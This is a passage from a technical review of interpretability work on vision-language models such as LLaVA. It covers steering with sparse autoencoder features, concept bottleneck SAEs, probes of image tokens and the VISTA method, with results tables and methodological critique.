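|---|---|---|
| Insertion: concept appears | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Insertion: answer still follows the request | 85.8 | 66.2 |
| Insertion: both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Suppression: concept is gone | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Suppression: unrelated content remains | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Suppression: both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

SAE features did less damage to the rest of the answer, but they were no better at inserting or removing the concept itself. Part of this advantage could come from the choice of strength, since a weaker push along the difference-in-means direction would presumably do less damage too. Comparing the methods over a range of strengths would settle this. Even with SAE features, more than half of the insertions and nearly half of the suppressions failed at least one criterion.

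In a second test, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to name the content of a white image in one word while they set one of 1,000 features to 100. They measured the CLIP similarity between the word and the 16 images that activate the feature most. Steering raised this similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. ImageNet pictures have an average similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random ones. The paper reports a 22% increase, which understates the effect, because on a scale where random names are 0% and correct names are 100%, the similarity rose from about 28% to 76%.

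Some features failed to steer the output, and others had a less specific effect than their top images implied. A feature for golden retrievers, for example, could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may not distinguish such fine categories well, or that its language model may not be perfectly aligned with CLIP. In either case, CLIP could represent the breed even though the caption doesn't name it.

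### Features that are both interpretable and steerable

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined how often a feature with a clear meaning also steers the output. They trained the same kind of SAE on layer 22 and scored all 65,536 features for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measures how well a feature's activations match the word that the labelling method CLIP-Dissect assigns to it. To score steerability, they set the feature to a high value, showed LLaVA a white image, asked for one word, and compared that word with the feature's label using a language model's sentence vectors.

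Of the features, 18.84% scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, 19.87% on interpretability alone, 25.03% on steerability alone, and 36.26% on neither. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% of the features would score above average on both (38.7% × 43.9%), so interpretable features were hardly more likely than others to be steerable.

Using the average as the threshold also guarantees that many features fall below it. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore tried a second threshold for steerability, the average score of the stream's original coordinates, and the share of features with both properties rose to 29.14%. A feature's steerability score also depends on its label. A feature that reliably makes LLaVA answer "web" would get a lower score if CLIP-Dissect had labelled it "spider".

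They also checked whether the dictionary contained the concepts a user might want. At least one feature had a matching label for 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, but for only 72.8% and 55.3% of the concepts in two larger lists related to ImageNet. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only its best label, so a concept can seem to be missing when its feature was labelled with a near-synonym, and the true gaps may be smaller.

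Their remedy, the concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE), keeps the 30,000 features with the highest sum of the two scores and adds about 2,200 units for concepts that the remaining features lack. The new reconstruction of a state v is

v̂ = D z + b + D′ top₅(c), with c = E′(v − b)

where z holds the activations of the old features, D their directions, and c one value for each added concept. E′ and D′ are learned matrices, and top₅ keeps the five highest values. Training has three goals. The reconstruction should be close to v, the values in c should match the zero-shot scores of a smaller CLIP model for the same concepts, and encoding v̂ again should give matching values. The third goal is meant to make the units steerable, but training never runs LLaVA itself.

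The table shows the average scores for LLaVA-1.5. The first steerability test sets all other features to zero, and the second keeps them at their values for a white image.

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, others zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
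| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The gain in steerability comes entirely from discarding features. The kept features alone score slightly higher than the complete CB-SAE, as expected, since Kulkarni and colleagues selected them partly for this score. The added units are less steerable than the kept features but more steerable than the original average, even though they cover concepts the SAE had not found. Their high interpretability partly reflects their training, because the training target and the interpretability test both use CLIP's similarity between images and words. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly with the smaller dictionary, from 74.07% with the original reconstruction to 73.78% with the new one.

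Individual results were mixed. Units for "face", "rubber" and "mansion" made LLaVA answer with exactly those words, but the unit for "canine" produced "computer" and the unit for "heel" produced "foot".

Kulkarni and colleagues also applied the method to UnCLIP, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 that takes its input from a CLIP ViT-L. They measured steerability by comparing the DINOv2 vectors of the generated picture and the feature's top images. The CB-SAE improved this score by only about 2%. The generator sometimes produced noise, more often with the original SAE's features than with the added units.

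Steerability in LLaVA was a poor predictor of steerability in UnCLIP, with a correlation of 0.06 across 1,329 concepts that had a unit in both systems. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that steerability depends largely on the model that receives the activations. But the two systems also use different CLIP models, layers and numbers of tokens, so some of the disagreement could arise within CLIP.

### Image content inside the language model

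The connector's output enters the language model's residual stream. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) followed image content through this stream in LLaVA-Next 7b, which also joins CLIP to Vicuna with a two-layer MLP. They trained linear probes to predict an image's ImageNet class from the average state of all its image tokens at a given layer. Throughout the language model, the probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the features of image encoders such as DINO.

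To find out where the model uses this information, they computed the difference between the average states of two classes and added it to every image token. GPT-4o-mini rated how far the answer had shifted toward the new class and whether it was still coherent, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings. Steering worked best in early to middle layers and less well in later ones, although the class could still be read from the later layers.

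In the ablation experiments, setting all image tokens to zero severely damaged the coherence of the answers in early layers but hardly changed it after layer 12. Rajaram and colleagues infer that the necessary image information has moved to the text tokens by then. Coherence is a weak measure of this, because a fluent description of the wrong object would also score well. Checking whether the answers were still correct would test the inference more directly. The decline in steering also supports it, since editing image tokens should have no effect once later layers no longer use them.

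The steered answers often kept parts of the original scene. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", LLaVA-Next described a picnic. The edit added food, and the language model supplied a setting that fits both food and a field.

Directions taken from text steered image tokens no better than random vectors. This was true of both the difference between the output vectors of two class names and the difference between the states the language model computes when it reads those names. The model therefore seems to represent a pictured dog and the word "dog" differently in the layers where image tokens matter most.

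Findings from SAEs trained on layers 8 to 24 of the language model are consistent with this result. Human raters found more features in deeper layers that responded to the same concept in pictures and in text, so the overlap grows mainly after the image tokens have lost much of their influence. A steering direction rebuilt from about 20 SAE features worked nearly as well as the original. In contrast, adversarial attacks, which change an answer through small, optimised changes to the pixels, altered hundreds of features, and those that changed most seemed unrelated to the new answer.

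### Using a text dictionary for images

Researchers have already trained and labelled large SAEs for the text states of some language models. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, use such a dictionary for images as well. Their method, VISTA, trains a linear connector between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. It adds a second term to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

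loss = answer loss + average of ‖SAEₗ(e) − e‖² over image tokens and layers l

Here e is the state of an image token at layer l of the language model, and SAEₗ(e) is its reconstruction by the text SAE for that layer. The second term is small when a few text features can describe the image token. Kravets and colleagues applied this term to the first five layers. They then took the three most active features per layer, and another model judged whether at least one of their labels matched something in the image. For DINOv2 with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of matches roughly tripled on average.

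VISTA creates this correspondence between images and text through training, so its results don't show that an ordinary LLaVA has it. With ordinary training, image tokens came to resemble text only in the late layers of Gemma, and didn't come to resemble it in any layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

Kravets and colleagues compared CLIP's ViT-L/14 with DINOv2 of the same size and with I-JEPA, a larger model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. For features that matched an object, they checked whether the token with the highest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. They also steered the tokens in that box for 100 images, subtracting a text feature's direction to remove the object or adding another to replace it. An answer scored 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it succeeded but the answer added details that were not in the image, and 2 if it succeeded without them.

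| Encoder | Language model | Inside the box | Removal (0 to 2) | Replacement (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| CLIP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| I-JEPA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
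| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 1.29 | 1.56 |

DINOv2 did best with every language model. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to its contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to summarize the whole image but does little to preserve local detail in the patches. The loss can't be the whole explanation, because the same CLIP encoder scored 0.201 with one language model and 0.642 with another. The test also counts only the most active token, which in CLIP could easily be a high-norm token in the background. Repeating the test without high-norm tokens would show how much they lower the score. Gandelsman and colleagues got useful outlines of objects from CLIP's patch contributions, so its patches keep some local information.

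According to the abstract, VISTA improves removal by 35% and replacement by 47% over the best methods that edit the image encoder. Those figures compare VISTA on DINOv2 with edits to CLIP. The best alternatives were the SAE method of Pach and colleagues for removal, which scored 1.06, and PatchSAE from Lim and colleagues for replacement, which scored 0.99. VISTA on CLIP scored lower than both with all three language models. With Gemma-2-2B, it also scored lower than the same edits with an ordinary connector, which scored 0.46 for removal and 0.38 for replacement. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from using DINOv2 instead of CLIP.

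The comparison may also understate what Pach and colleagues' method can do. Kravets and colleagues describe the SAE they tested as trained on global CLIP tokens, whereas Pach and colleagues used random individual tokens for their steering experiments. In the comparison, the method removed the object from the description in 95 of 100 cases, but in 84 of them the new description contained details that were not in the image.

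### What a changed caption proves about CLIP

If editing a direction makes LLaVA's caption mention pencils, LLaVA responds to that direction, but this doesn't show that CLIP uses it to classify images. Suppose a patch state has two coordinates, (2, 3), and CLIP's last layer reads only the first while LLaVA's connector reads only the second. Adding 5 to the second coordinate changes the connector's input from 3 to 8 but leaves CLIP's classification unchanged.

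Something similar is possible in LLaVA because CLIP's last layer and the connector learned to use the patch states for different purposes. CLIP classifies with the class token, and after layer 22 a patch can influence that token only through the attention heads of layer 23. The connector receives every patch directly, and it was trained to help the language model answer questions, many of which need details that a caption would leave out.

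The output also depends heavily on the model that produces it. Language models are trained to write plausible sentences and image generators to produce plausible pictures, so both can turn a vague or unnatural input into something specific, such as the picnic in the hay field. A striking result is therefore more convincing if random directions of the same length have no similar effect. The values of 50 and 100 in the LLaVA experiments may also be unnaturally high, like the strength of 150 that Joseph and colleagues used.

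Testing whether CLIP itself uses a feature would take little extra work. After editing the patch tokens at layer 22, a researcher could also run CLIP's last layer, record how the zero-shot scores change, and compare this with the change in LLaVA's answer for the same images. Features that affect only LLaVA's answer would be used by the connector but not by CLIP's classification. A feature can also affect only CLIP's classification, as when a golden retriever feature changes the breed CLIP predicts but LLaVA just mentions a dog.
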